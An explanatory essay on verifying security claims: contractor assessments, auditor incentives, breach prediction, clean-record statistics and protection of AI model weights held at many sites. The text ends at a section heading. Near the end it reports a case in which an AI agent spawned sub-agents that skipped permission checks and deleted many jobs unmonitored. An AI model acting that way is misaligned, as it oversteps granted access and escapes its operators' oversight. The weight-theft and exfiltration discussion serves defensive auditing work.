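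The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the authorised firms. The Cyber AB and the department had ensured that all 11 met ten of the 12 requirements. On the other two requirements, the Cyber AB had authorised two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without verifying that the person in charge of quality control held the right certificate. It had authorised all 11 without adequately verifying that a certified assessor and a certified quality lead were on staff or under contract.

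None of this shows that any assessment was wrong. The inspector general concluded only that the department lacked assurance that the assessors were qualified. But the last fault affected every firm in the sample because the Cyber AB's verification method was inadequate, so it probably affected firms outside the sample too.

The underlying cause was that the Pentagon's chief information officer had no process for checking the Cyber AB's decisions and planned to rely on the body's accreditation under an international standard. The inspector general made ten recommendations, including one to create such a process. When the audit came out, the department had completed one and agreed on how to meet four, and the other five were unresolved.

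Somebody has to repeat part of the assessment work, because adding another checker at the top would not help much if that checker also only read certificates. For example, government assessors could reassess a few companies that a private firm has just passed. DIBCAC already has people who can do this, as it inspects the assessment firms' own computer systems before the Cyber AB authorises them.

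### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on what happens when auditors depend on their clients comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial, conducted with the regulator, that covered 473 plants.

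The researchers changed several rules at once for about half the plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants was assigned an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward a friendly report or shop around for a cheaper one. A second team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The remaining plants kept the old system, and the second team checked their auditors' readings too.

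Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. More than half the plants that had passed should therefore have failed. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings also fell just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the ordinary spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

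The trial tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Adopting only the central fee, for example, might achieve much less. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than security. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, while two honest assessors may disagree about whether a company's incident plan is good enough. And corruption in one regulatory system doesn't prove corruption in another. But the incentive was a common one, since a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year. CMMC creates the same incentive, because contractors can search an online marketplace of assessors and choose one.

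The Pentagon could copy most of the Gujarat design if it restarts Phase 2. The Cyber AB could assign assessors at random for a fixed fee, and DIBCAC could reassess a small random sample of the companies that passed. The Pentagon could also look for the Gujarat pattern in scores it already holds. If many contractors report 88 or 89 and hardly any report 86 or 87, that is a reason to visit those at or just above the passing score, although some of them will have stopped fixing things once they passed.

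Changing who pays auditors is not enough without the repeat checks. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed 16 audits of contractors' costs by private auditors working for the Pentagon rather than the contractors. Eleven broke professional auditing standards, and in eight the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. The inspector general chose audits that examined a lot of money and questioned little of it, so these figures can't be used to estimate the general rate. They do show that auditors can do too little work even when the company they audit isn't paying them.

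### What commercial security reports cover

One of the task force's options is to accept work done under other frameworks, which would include two documents that companies already show their customers. Both come from paid outside auditors and cover less than customers tend to assume.

In a SOC 2 report, a company's managers describe a system and state that its controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on that statement. The report must cover security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the way an organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. A certifier audits that system and issues a certificate.

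| Document | What the auditor judges | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and whether the controls operated effectively | A past period, usually three to twelve months |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the management system meets the standard | Three years, with smaller audits in between |

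Only the Type 2 report is direct evidence of operating effectiveness, and only for the period it names. If the organisation with 100 storerooms obtained a clean report for January to June, a customer reading it in November would learn nothing about the months after June. The auditor would also have tested only a sample of door records. The report's list of tests and exceptions is often more informative than the auditor's opinion, because an auditor can still give a clean opinion if the exceptions are minor or other controls make up for them.

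Scope matters even more for an organisation with many sites. The company defines the system that a SOC 2 report covers, and may leave out the controls of suppliers such as the data centre that houses its computers. An ISO 27001 certificate also covers only a stated scope, which could be a single office. The organisation must list which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and justify leaving out the others, but customers often see only the certificate. If the scope includes many sites, the certifier may visit only a sample.

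Neither document names a design basis threat or requires the auditor to try to break in. A clean report, like a high maturity score, is only indirect evidence that a skilled thief would fail, so a buyer worried about skilled thieves has to ask for the results of test attacks.

### The case for self-assessment

Despite these faults, self-assessment is the only kind of assessment that can reach every site. No plausible number of assessors could visit 200,000 companies. A company can also reassess itself whenever it changes its network, and its staff see things that visitors can miss, such as which server nobody has updated or which manager shares a password.

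How much of this reaches the regulator depends on what happens to a firm that admits a fault. A firm that would win a contract with 88 points and lose it with 87 has a strong reason not to admit one. In the United States, the False Claims Act counters this by punishing companies that knowingly or recklessly make false claims for government money, and by giving whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The whistleblower in the MORSE case, who worked inside the company, received $851,000. A former chief information officer brought the case that cost Penn State University $1.25 million in 2024. People like these have seen years of daily practice that an outside assessor cannot see.

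The government can act against contractors without waiting for a theft. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the department alleged inaccurate assessments and missing safeguards but no specific cyberattack or breach. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think contractors face greater legal risk now that outside assessments are suspended.

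That risk keeps most contractors honest only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a firm saves $300,000 by leaving gaps open and would pay $4.6 million if caught, as MORSE did. In the inspection game, lying costs the firm more than it saves, on average, once the chance of exposure passes about 6.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance, but published settlements are few relative to the number of contractors, and each depended on somebody finding out and acting. Legal enforcement is also slow. The ILC companies allegedly lacked required security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024. An outside assessor would probably have asked for those plans at the start of an assessment.

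Inspecting a random sample of firms would be enough for some purposes. The Cyber AB, whose existence depends on third-party verification, says in its response to the review that there is "absolutely no substitute" for it, which is too strong if it means that every company needs a visit. According to CSIS, the department continues to spot-check some contractors during the pause. If it inspected 200 randomly chosen self-assessed firms at $31,000 each, the fees would total $6.2 million, less than half the ILC settlement. A sample this small would deter few firms, but the department could use it to measure the average gap between claimed and inspected scores, and so know how heavily to discount the unchecked scores. To encourage honest self-assessments, it could penalise firms for the size of the gap and let an honest low score lead to a repair plan.

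## Do good scores and clean records predict fewer breaches?

Even an honestly reported score is of little use unless organisations with good scores suffer fewer losses. GAO reported in 2017 that, in 2015, US airport screeners passed every part of their annual proficiency review at the first attempt nearly 95 per cent of the time. Covert tests at around the same time found weaknesses in the screening of both passengers and checked bags.

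Attacks on aircraft are too rare to show whether good scores or clean records better predict them. Company computer networks are breached often enough for researchers to compare thousands of organisations' security with their later breaches.

### Forecasts from outside the network

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tried to forecast breaches from 258 measurements of each organisation's network, all taken from outside without its help. Five were signs of careless management, such as the share of the organisation's website certificates that browsers do not trust. Most of the others tracked how many of its internet addresses appeared each day on blacklists for sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks. The researchers used more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents, training a program on the earlier ones and testing it on the later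 ones. It flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and 10 per cent of the others.

This many false alarms matter when incidents are rare. The researchers divided the internet into about 2.9 million networks, and fewer than 1,000 had a reported incident. If 1,000 had one, the program would flag 900 of them and about 290,000 other networks, so only about one flagged network in 320 would have a reported incident. That is still about 80 times the rate among unflagged networks. Insurers could use such a forecast to set prices, and regulators could use it to choose which sites to visit, but a flag is weak evidence about any single organisation.

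The program may also have learned partly to recognise prominent organisations, because victims had to be prominent enough for somebody to report the incident, while the comparison group was drawn at random from address registries. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that most incidents go unreported, and said their method was not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. Two of the researchers were affiliated with QuadMetrics, a firm that sold risk ratings.

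The forecasts depended more on how long bursts of malicious activity lasted and how often they recurred than on how large they were. An organisation that is slow to clean up infected machines is probably slow to fix other things. The measurements are therefore symptoms of poor management, so a company that tidied up its certificates to improve its rating might be no safer.

Rating companies now sell similar scores. SecurityScorecard (2024) says organisations it rates F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it rates A, based on more than 15,000 breaches. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the ratio does not show how often A-rated organisations suffer breaches.

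### Attractive targets buy more security

Some studies have found that better-protected organisations suffer more breaches. Gandal, Moore and colleagues describe two studies of US hospitals that seem to conflict in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. One found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. The other separated investment before a breach from investment after it, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a later breach. The first result is probably partly due to hospitals buying security after an attack.

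Attractive targets also distort the comparison because they invest more in security and face more attacks. Suppose 1,000 banks and 1,000 bakeries can each choose strong or weak security, and strong security halves the breach risk for both.

| | Strong security | Breaches | Weak security | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 800 firms | 80 (10%) | 200 firms | 40 (20%) |
| Bakeries | 200 firms | 2 (1%) | 800 firms | 16 (2%) |
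| All firms | 1,000 firms | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 firms | 56 (5.6%) |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that strong security causes breaches.

*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of the evidence on cyber risk, uses a causal model to separate an organisation's security from the threat it faces and its exposure, meaning how much it has for attackers to attack. It shows that simple statistics make higher spending, or even installing updates, look harmful. In studies that account for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences in how often attackers get in, especially if researchers measure security in several ways. But Woods and Böhme could not say which security measures reduce harm, an answer they called "unavailable based on current evidence", according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a later review of 18 studies.

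In an example of exposure from the later review, the number of addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. This does not mean that security hardly matters, since a company with a thousand times as many websites will host more bad ones even if it is equally careful. An auditor should compare companies of similar size, or count abuse per website.

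Gandal and colleagues used a different method to separate cause from effect. An official Israeli survey in 2020 and 2021 asked firms which of 20 listed precautions they had and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. The researchers studied the 993 firms that knew of a government security directive issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. The researchers then used an instrument, a variable that affects a firm's incidents only through how much security the firm has. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directive.

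The 384 firms that had done so averaged 15.8 precautions, and 42 per cent of them had handled an attack. The other 609 averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49 per cent had handled one. If the directive worked only through the number of precautions, each extra precaution was associated with a fall of roughly 6 percentage points (7 points for 1.1 precautions). The full analysis, which also allows for size, industry and internet use, estimates that for the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions, such as two-factor login and keeping systems up to date, cuts the chance of an incident in a year from 80 to 42 per cent.

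The study's weak point is the assumption behind its instrument. A firm that works through a directive of more than 140 pages probably has careful managers, and they may prevent incidents in ways that the 20 listed precautions do not capture. The researchers treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, so some of the credit may belong to the managers rather than the precautions. The survey also counted failed attacks that a firm had to handle, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The result is good evidence that security reduces incidents, but weaker evidence of how much it reduces serious loss.

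### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurers learn of many losses that companies never publish, because clients must report a loss to get paid. According to the 2024 review, having fewer points of entry for attackers and installing security updates quickly were consistently the best predictors of fewer incidents. One insurer's clients were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim if they ran software its maker no longer supported.

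Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compares clients' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. Each additional 25 per cent of computers with software that detects and blocks intrusions was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, covering all computers rather than none would be associated with a likelihood about a third lower. Marsh is an insurance broker that also advises clients on these controls. Organisations that rehearse probably do other things well too, which could explain some of the difference.

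A valuable control can be a poor predictor of breaches. In a study of Microsoft accounts, two-factor login cut the risk of an intruder taking over an account by 99 per cent. But in an earlier Marsh study of whole organisations, it was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the 11 controls studied. One reason, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), is that nearly every organisation now has two-factor login in some form. A control that everybody has cannot explain why some organisations suffer breaches and others don't. For the same reason, a checklist that nearly every site passes is of little use for choosing which sites to inspect, even if every item on it is essential.

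The 2024 review also cites a finding that suggests confounding. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69 per cent of those with two-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Two-factor login does not help restore locked files, so the organisations that used it were probably better run and also had good backups.

Newer studies give mixed results. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that adding details about an organisation improved forecasts based on its industry and revenue, although it relied on public incident data. In *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, 18 per cent of firms reported an incident in 2021. Firms with one or two security staff were about 7 percentage points more likely to report one than firms with none, a difference just short of statistical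 significance. Firms with no security measures were not detectably more likely to report one. Riskier firms may be more likely to hire security staff, and firms without any may fail to notice break-ins.

Together, these studies make it likely that organisations with good security suffer fewer ordinary breaches than similar organisations without it. They provide much less evidence about a foreign intelligence service that secretly copies a design, since such theft seldom leads to an insurance claim or a news report.

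### How many clean years support a claim?

Operators often cite a record without incidents as proof that their security works, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many site-years the record covers. A site-year is one site operating for one year. If thefts are independent of each other, the zero-failure rule for clean tests also applies to clean site-years. After three clean years, the organisation with 100 storerooms could support a claim that the yearly theft rate per storeroom is below 1 per cent. It would need 30 clean years to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

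The organisation with copies of one secret design at 20 sites needs to keep the yearly risk at each site to about 0.05 per cent. It would need about 6,000 clean site-years, or 300 years at all 20 sites, to support that figure from its record alone.

The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same point about safety-critical software in 1993, arguing that operating experience alone cannot establish very high reliability. Suppose an auditor begins with no view about the theft rate, treating every possible rate as equally likely. After *n* clean site-years, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is about

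*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Three hundred clean site-years therefore give only an even chance that the next 300 will be clean.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets auditors use what they have learned from inspecting sites without claiming to know too much. The auditor states only a limited belief, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with it. Suppose an auditor is 50 per cent confident, from inspections, that the yearly theft rate is at most 0.1 per cent, and wants to know whether it is below 1 per cent. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly 0.1 per cent or just over 1 per cent. After 300 clean site-years, the auditor's confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent rises to at least 94 per cent. With an initial confidence of 90 per cent, it rises to at least 99 per cent, but with an initial confidence of 10 per cent, the method supports only 63 per cent.

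If the auditor can say only that the rate has a 50 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent, then in the worst case the rate is just below or just above 1 per cent. A clean record hardly distinguishes the two, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 50 per cent however long the record runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends such pessimistic answers, arguing that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. The auditor can do better by inspecting the sites more closely, which would justify a stronger starting belief.

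The paper also discusses operators that suffer a theft, fix the weakness and want to start counting clean years again from zero. Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the theft, and assume that the repair made no difference.

All these calculations treat site-years as independent, but insurance data show that they often are not. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) traced more than 5,000 claims from 2020 to 2024 to just over 150 shared events, or about 33 claims per event. At-Bay's *The 2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), based on more than 100,000 policy-years, linked one widely used device to a 53 per cent rise in ransomware claims. If all the risk at the 100 storerooms came from a flaw in one shared lock, three clean years would count as three observations instead of 300, and would be compatible with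 a yearly chance of disaster as high as 63 per cent.

A clean record may also mean that few attackers tried. Mid-sized and large companies in Europe make cyber insurance claims much less often than those in the United States, and Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) mentions both their likelihood of being attacked and their controls. A site's old record is not a reliable guide if the site moves to a more dangerous neighbourhood or starts to hold something more valuable.

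### Thefts that nobody notices

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so data theft is harder to notice than the theft of a laptop. A recorded theft rate, like a count of items caught at a checkpoint, therefore depends on the share that somebody notices. If, for illustration, the operator notices one theft in five, a true rate of 1 per cent produces a recorded rate of 0.2 per cent. The auditor then needs about five times as many clean site-years to rule out a true rate of 1 per cent as if every theft were noticed.

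| Claim about the yearly theft rate per site | Clean site-years needed if the operator notices every theft | If it notices one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 299 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

Now suppose the 100 storerooms hold files, the true theft rate is 1 per cent, and the operator has three years of records. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one theft has taken place, but a 55 per cent chance that the operator has noticed none and so has a clean record.

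Poor detection can also make a bad site look better than a good one. If one group of sites has thefts at a rate of 1 per 100 site-years and detects 80 per cent of them, it records 0.8 per 100 site-years. A group that has 3 thefts per 100 site-years and detects 20 per cent of them records 0.6, so an auditor who rewarded the lower figure would be rewarding poor detection.

A clean record may only mean that a breach has not yet been discovered, as the SolarWinds case showed. Russian hackers broke into the Texas software firm's systems as early as October 2019 and hid malicious code in the updates it sent to customers. According to FDD's *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), the hackers took data from US government agencies for more than a year before the security firm FireEye exposed them in December 2020. During that time, the agencies' records would have shown none of these thefts. Auditors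 should therefore give less weight to the latest year or two of any record, because thefts from that period may still come to light.

An operator can estimate the share of thefts it notices by having authorised testers copy marked dummy files and counting how many of the copies its staff detect. The estimate is imprecise unless there are many tests. If staff notice two of ten, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. Supporting a theft rate below 1 per cent could then take from about 540 to 12,000 site-years without a detected theft. The estimate also applies only to the methods the testers used, and a skilled thief may use methods that are harder to detect. If the auditor has no evidence about detection, a clean record sets no upper limit on the number of thefts.

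### Attacks that never came

Security can also work by deterring attackers, and deterred attacks leave no data. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, part of TSA, puts armed officers on selected flights and cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. Officials told GAO that deterring attacks was one of the service's main contributions. But GAO reported in 2017 that TSA had no information on whether the marshals deterred anyone, or on the deterrent effect of any of its other aviation security measures. The service's only performance measure was an index of how well it met its flight coverage targets, which is an output measure.

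Officials reasonably said that deterrence was difficult to model, measure and quantify. We would expect a year without hijackings whether marshals had deterred several groups of hijackers or nobody had planned a hijacking. Stronger cockpit doors and better screening may also have deterred some of the same attackers.

GAO accepted that measurement was hard but argued that TSA could still learn something. It pointed to OMB's advice to use proxy measures closely tied to the outcome, and suggested simulations in which testers play would-be attackers and decide what to do. Researchers at a government-funded centre on the economics of terrorism proposed letting covert testers choose their own method of attack. Their choices could show which security measures an attacker would try to avoid.

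TSA then studied "threat shifting", or how adversaries change their plans in response to the security they perceive. From 2018 through 2021, its analysts examined how the agency could influence attackers by changing, for example, how visible, frequent or predictable a measure was. The studies covered checkpoints, the screening of checked bags for explosives, and air marshals. Officials said they had used the results in decisions about new measures, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) repeats that TSA should now understand deterrence better, but does not estimate how many attacks the marshals deter. The air marshal service had requested $843 million for fiscal year 2025.

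Threat shifting, in which a deterred attacker goes somewhere else, matters for any programme with many sites. If a visible guard at one storeroom sends thieves to another of the organisation's storerooms, the first site's record improves but the organisation gains nothing. The guard might be worth the money if thieves gave up or moved to a much harder target.

An operator could test this cheaply by describing the same five sites to 40 testers and asking each to choose a target and a method. Half of the testers would be told that one site has a visible guard. If ten of the 20 testers in the other group choose that site, and only two of the 20 who were told about the guard do, the guard deters testers. Comparing the two groups' remaining choices would show which sites and methods testers chose instead.

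Testers should not work for the sites they are judging. TSA found that airport screeners did worse on covert tests run by an outside contractor than on the same tests run by local TSA staff at the same airports. Even independent testers may take risks that real thieves would avoid, because they don't face prison if they are caught.

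## What would have to be shown for AI model weights held at many sites?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A developer that keeps them at 20 sites is in the same position as the organisation with 20 copies of one secret design. A theft from any one site gives the thief the whole model, so the weakest site matters more than the average one. The developer may not notice the theft, because its own copy is still there.

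*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, examines how to protect weights from theft. Training a leading model takes a great deal of data, computing and expertise. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids nearly all of that. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. Running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) when RAND wrote. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that developers impose on customers.

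Once a copy of a model's weights leaks, nobody can get it back. RAND counted at least one such leak of a leading model and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks seem to have started with someone who had received a copy legitimately. Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. An audit confined to the developers' own buildings would have missed both.

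### Where the copies are

The computers that train a model hold its weights, and so does every data centre that runs it for users. Researchers also need copies for experiments. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops but predicted that developers would move them into data centres.

AI developers rent much of their computing from other companies. According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post from November 2025, Amazon and Google data centres already held the weights of Anthropic's Claude models when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host them too. OpenAI has announced computing deals with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, among others. These announcements name companies but not the buildings that hold weights, so outsiders cannot count the sites. The post reports that Anthropic's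 head of security, Jason Clinton, said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Each site may also hold several versions of a model, so 20 sites with five versions each would have 100 copies to protect. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists internal versions that include some without safeguards, some trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour, and some tuned for cybersecurity work. A thief might prefer one of these to the public version. The essay notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report grouped such versions under the parent model's name instead of listing each one.

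The size of weights makes them easier to protect than other secrets. They take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces on a network, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture. RAND also pointed out that most people who use the weights don't need to read them, so developers can give staff an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

### RAND's five levels

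RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop, so each level is a kind of design basis threat.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations |
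| 5 | The most capable agencies, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND worded the top level more cautiously than the others. A level 5 system is one for which somebody could "plausibly" make the claim.

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* says they fall into nine groups, including running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials. RAND kept a route on the list if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, so the estimates are averages of informed opinion from 2024, not test results. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked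 at frontier AI companies, and most commented on only a minority of the routes.

RAND also proposed a preliminary set of controls for each level, so a claim to be "at level 3" can mean either that the developer has the controls on the level 3 list or that it can stop a crime syndicate. An auditor can establish the first by checking that the controls are in place. Whether the developer can stop a crime syndicate also depends on how well staff use the controls and on what crime syndicates can currently do.

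RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the know-how behind the models, with 44 attack routes and five matching levels. Know-how is harder to guard because a thief can learn some of it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND calls this framework descriptive. A developer can use it to find out what stopping a given attacker would require, but must decide for itself which attacker to plan for.

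### What developers claim

Anthropic has published the most specific claim. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic promised in its policy that models under the standard would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ASL-3 is separate from RAND's level 3, though the two cover similar attackers.

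Anthropic updated this account in its August 2026 risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not "sophisticated" insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could stop those attackers yet. It listed ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its networks, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that machines run only approved programs. In the public version, it blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

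Other developers have been less clear about the attackers they are defending against. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set a security standard for its more dangerous models but did not specify which attackers the standard should stop. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year recommended controls roughly equal to RAND's security levels 2 to 4, depending on a model's abilities.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI responded that it used several layers of protection, and Anthropic responded that stopping state-backed attackers would take more investment.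 The rating is broadly consistent with what Anthropic had published, but a single company-wide rating could hide a weaker site.

### Who counts as an insider?

Habryka, who wrote the November 2025 post and runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned whether the protection against corporate espionage teams promised in Anthropic's policy held at its cloud providers. He argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could probably extract the weights from its own company's data centres if a senior executive backed it, though only at great risk to the business. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year.

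Clinton replied that the same protections applied in every cloud environment. He and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, added that a May 2025 change to the policy had excluded this threat because it excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky thought the term could naturally include people at partner companies, but Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's own people. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights and said he would push for clearer wording.

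Neither side showed that anybody could have taken the weights, but their disagreement affects what an auditor has to test. If a cloud company's engineers count as outside attackers, the auditor should have testers in that role try to get the weights. If they count as sophisticated insiders, the claim doesn't cover them, and an auditor could approve it even if those engineers could steal the model. The number of people matters too. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is about 22 per cent with 2,500 people and under 1 per cent with 75.

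*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that a company's most dangerous models are often those it uses only internally, and that developers should list every version, assess each one and give the riskiest stronger protection than the public model. It also asks developers to publish dates by which they will reach level 4. It credits Anthropic with adopting one level 4 control, the approved-programs rule, and with progress towards another, limits on outgoing data. Anthropic sets these limits through its network settings, while level 4 calls for them to be built into the hardware.

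### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the infrastructure they run on. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. For unpublished weights, the code's suggested measures include a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption, and monitoring of access. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

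California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The law sets no minimum level of security. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign agency could copy a model without the developer having to report it.

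Neither set of rules requires a particular RAND level. The European code is more useful to auditors because they can check a register of locations.

### Turning the claim into tests

The claim that model weights are "protected against criminal groups" is too vague to test. The developer first has to describe the criminals, including how many there are, what tools and how much time they have, and whether they can bribe staff. The claim then breaks into parts that an auditor can try to refute.

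| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | A register, compared with a separate search of storage at every site | The developer, and cloud providers for disks and backups |
| Only approved people can reach each copy | Lists of accounts, access logs, records of who can enter server rooms, and failed attempts by testers | The developer for accounts, and providers for buildings and their own staff |
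| Nobody can send a whole model out quickly | Network settings, and timed attempts to send out dummy files | The developer and the providers |
| An attempt raises an alarm that somebody acts on | The share of trial thefts that staff notice, and how long they take | The security teams of both |
| Contractors apply the same controls | The same tests at each contractor | The contractor, if its contract allows the tests |

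The register of copies comes first because nobody can test the protection of a copy they don't know about. Comparing the register with a separate automated scan shows roughly how many copies are missing from it. Suppose the register lists 90 copies and the scan finds 80, of which 72 are on the register. The scan therefore found 80 per cent of the registered copies. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, there are about 100 copies in total. The register and the scan together account for 98 of them, which leaves about two that nobody has located, and a thief needs only one. The estimate will be too low if the register and the scan both miss copies in the same places, such as laptops that are switched off.

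Access is harder to check at rented sites, since the developer may control every account on a machine but not who can open the cabinet. Amazon has worked on this problem by building its Nitro servers without an administrator account that could override their protections. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in it. The review is good evidence that an Amazon employee can't log in and read a customer's data, but much weaker evidence that the data would be safe from a skilled attacker with physical possession of the hardware for a day.

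The limit on outgoing data gives the guards time to respond, as the walls and doors do in the storeroom calculation. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second has all of them in under six hours. If the limit leaves the thief only one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, so the auditor has to test the limit and the alarm together. A thief who has broken into 20 sites could take a different twentieth of the file from each and finish in a little over a day, even though every site kept to its limit. The developer therefore needs to add up suspicious traffic across all its providers. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

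Alarms need testing where there is the least monitoring. In its August report, Anthropic described an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No automated monitoring covered any of these agents, and Anthropic found out because of the deletion. A program that copied files would have left no such sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

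In these tests, a program can try to send out a dummy file from every site every night. Inspectors looking for a single defective site, by contrast, have to visit nearly all the sites, which is rarely practical. Sampling is still necessary for checks that need a person, such as finding out who can walk into the server room.

### The April 2026 access case

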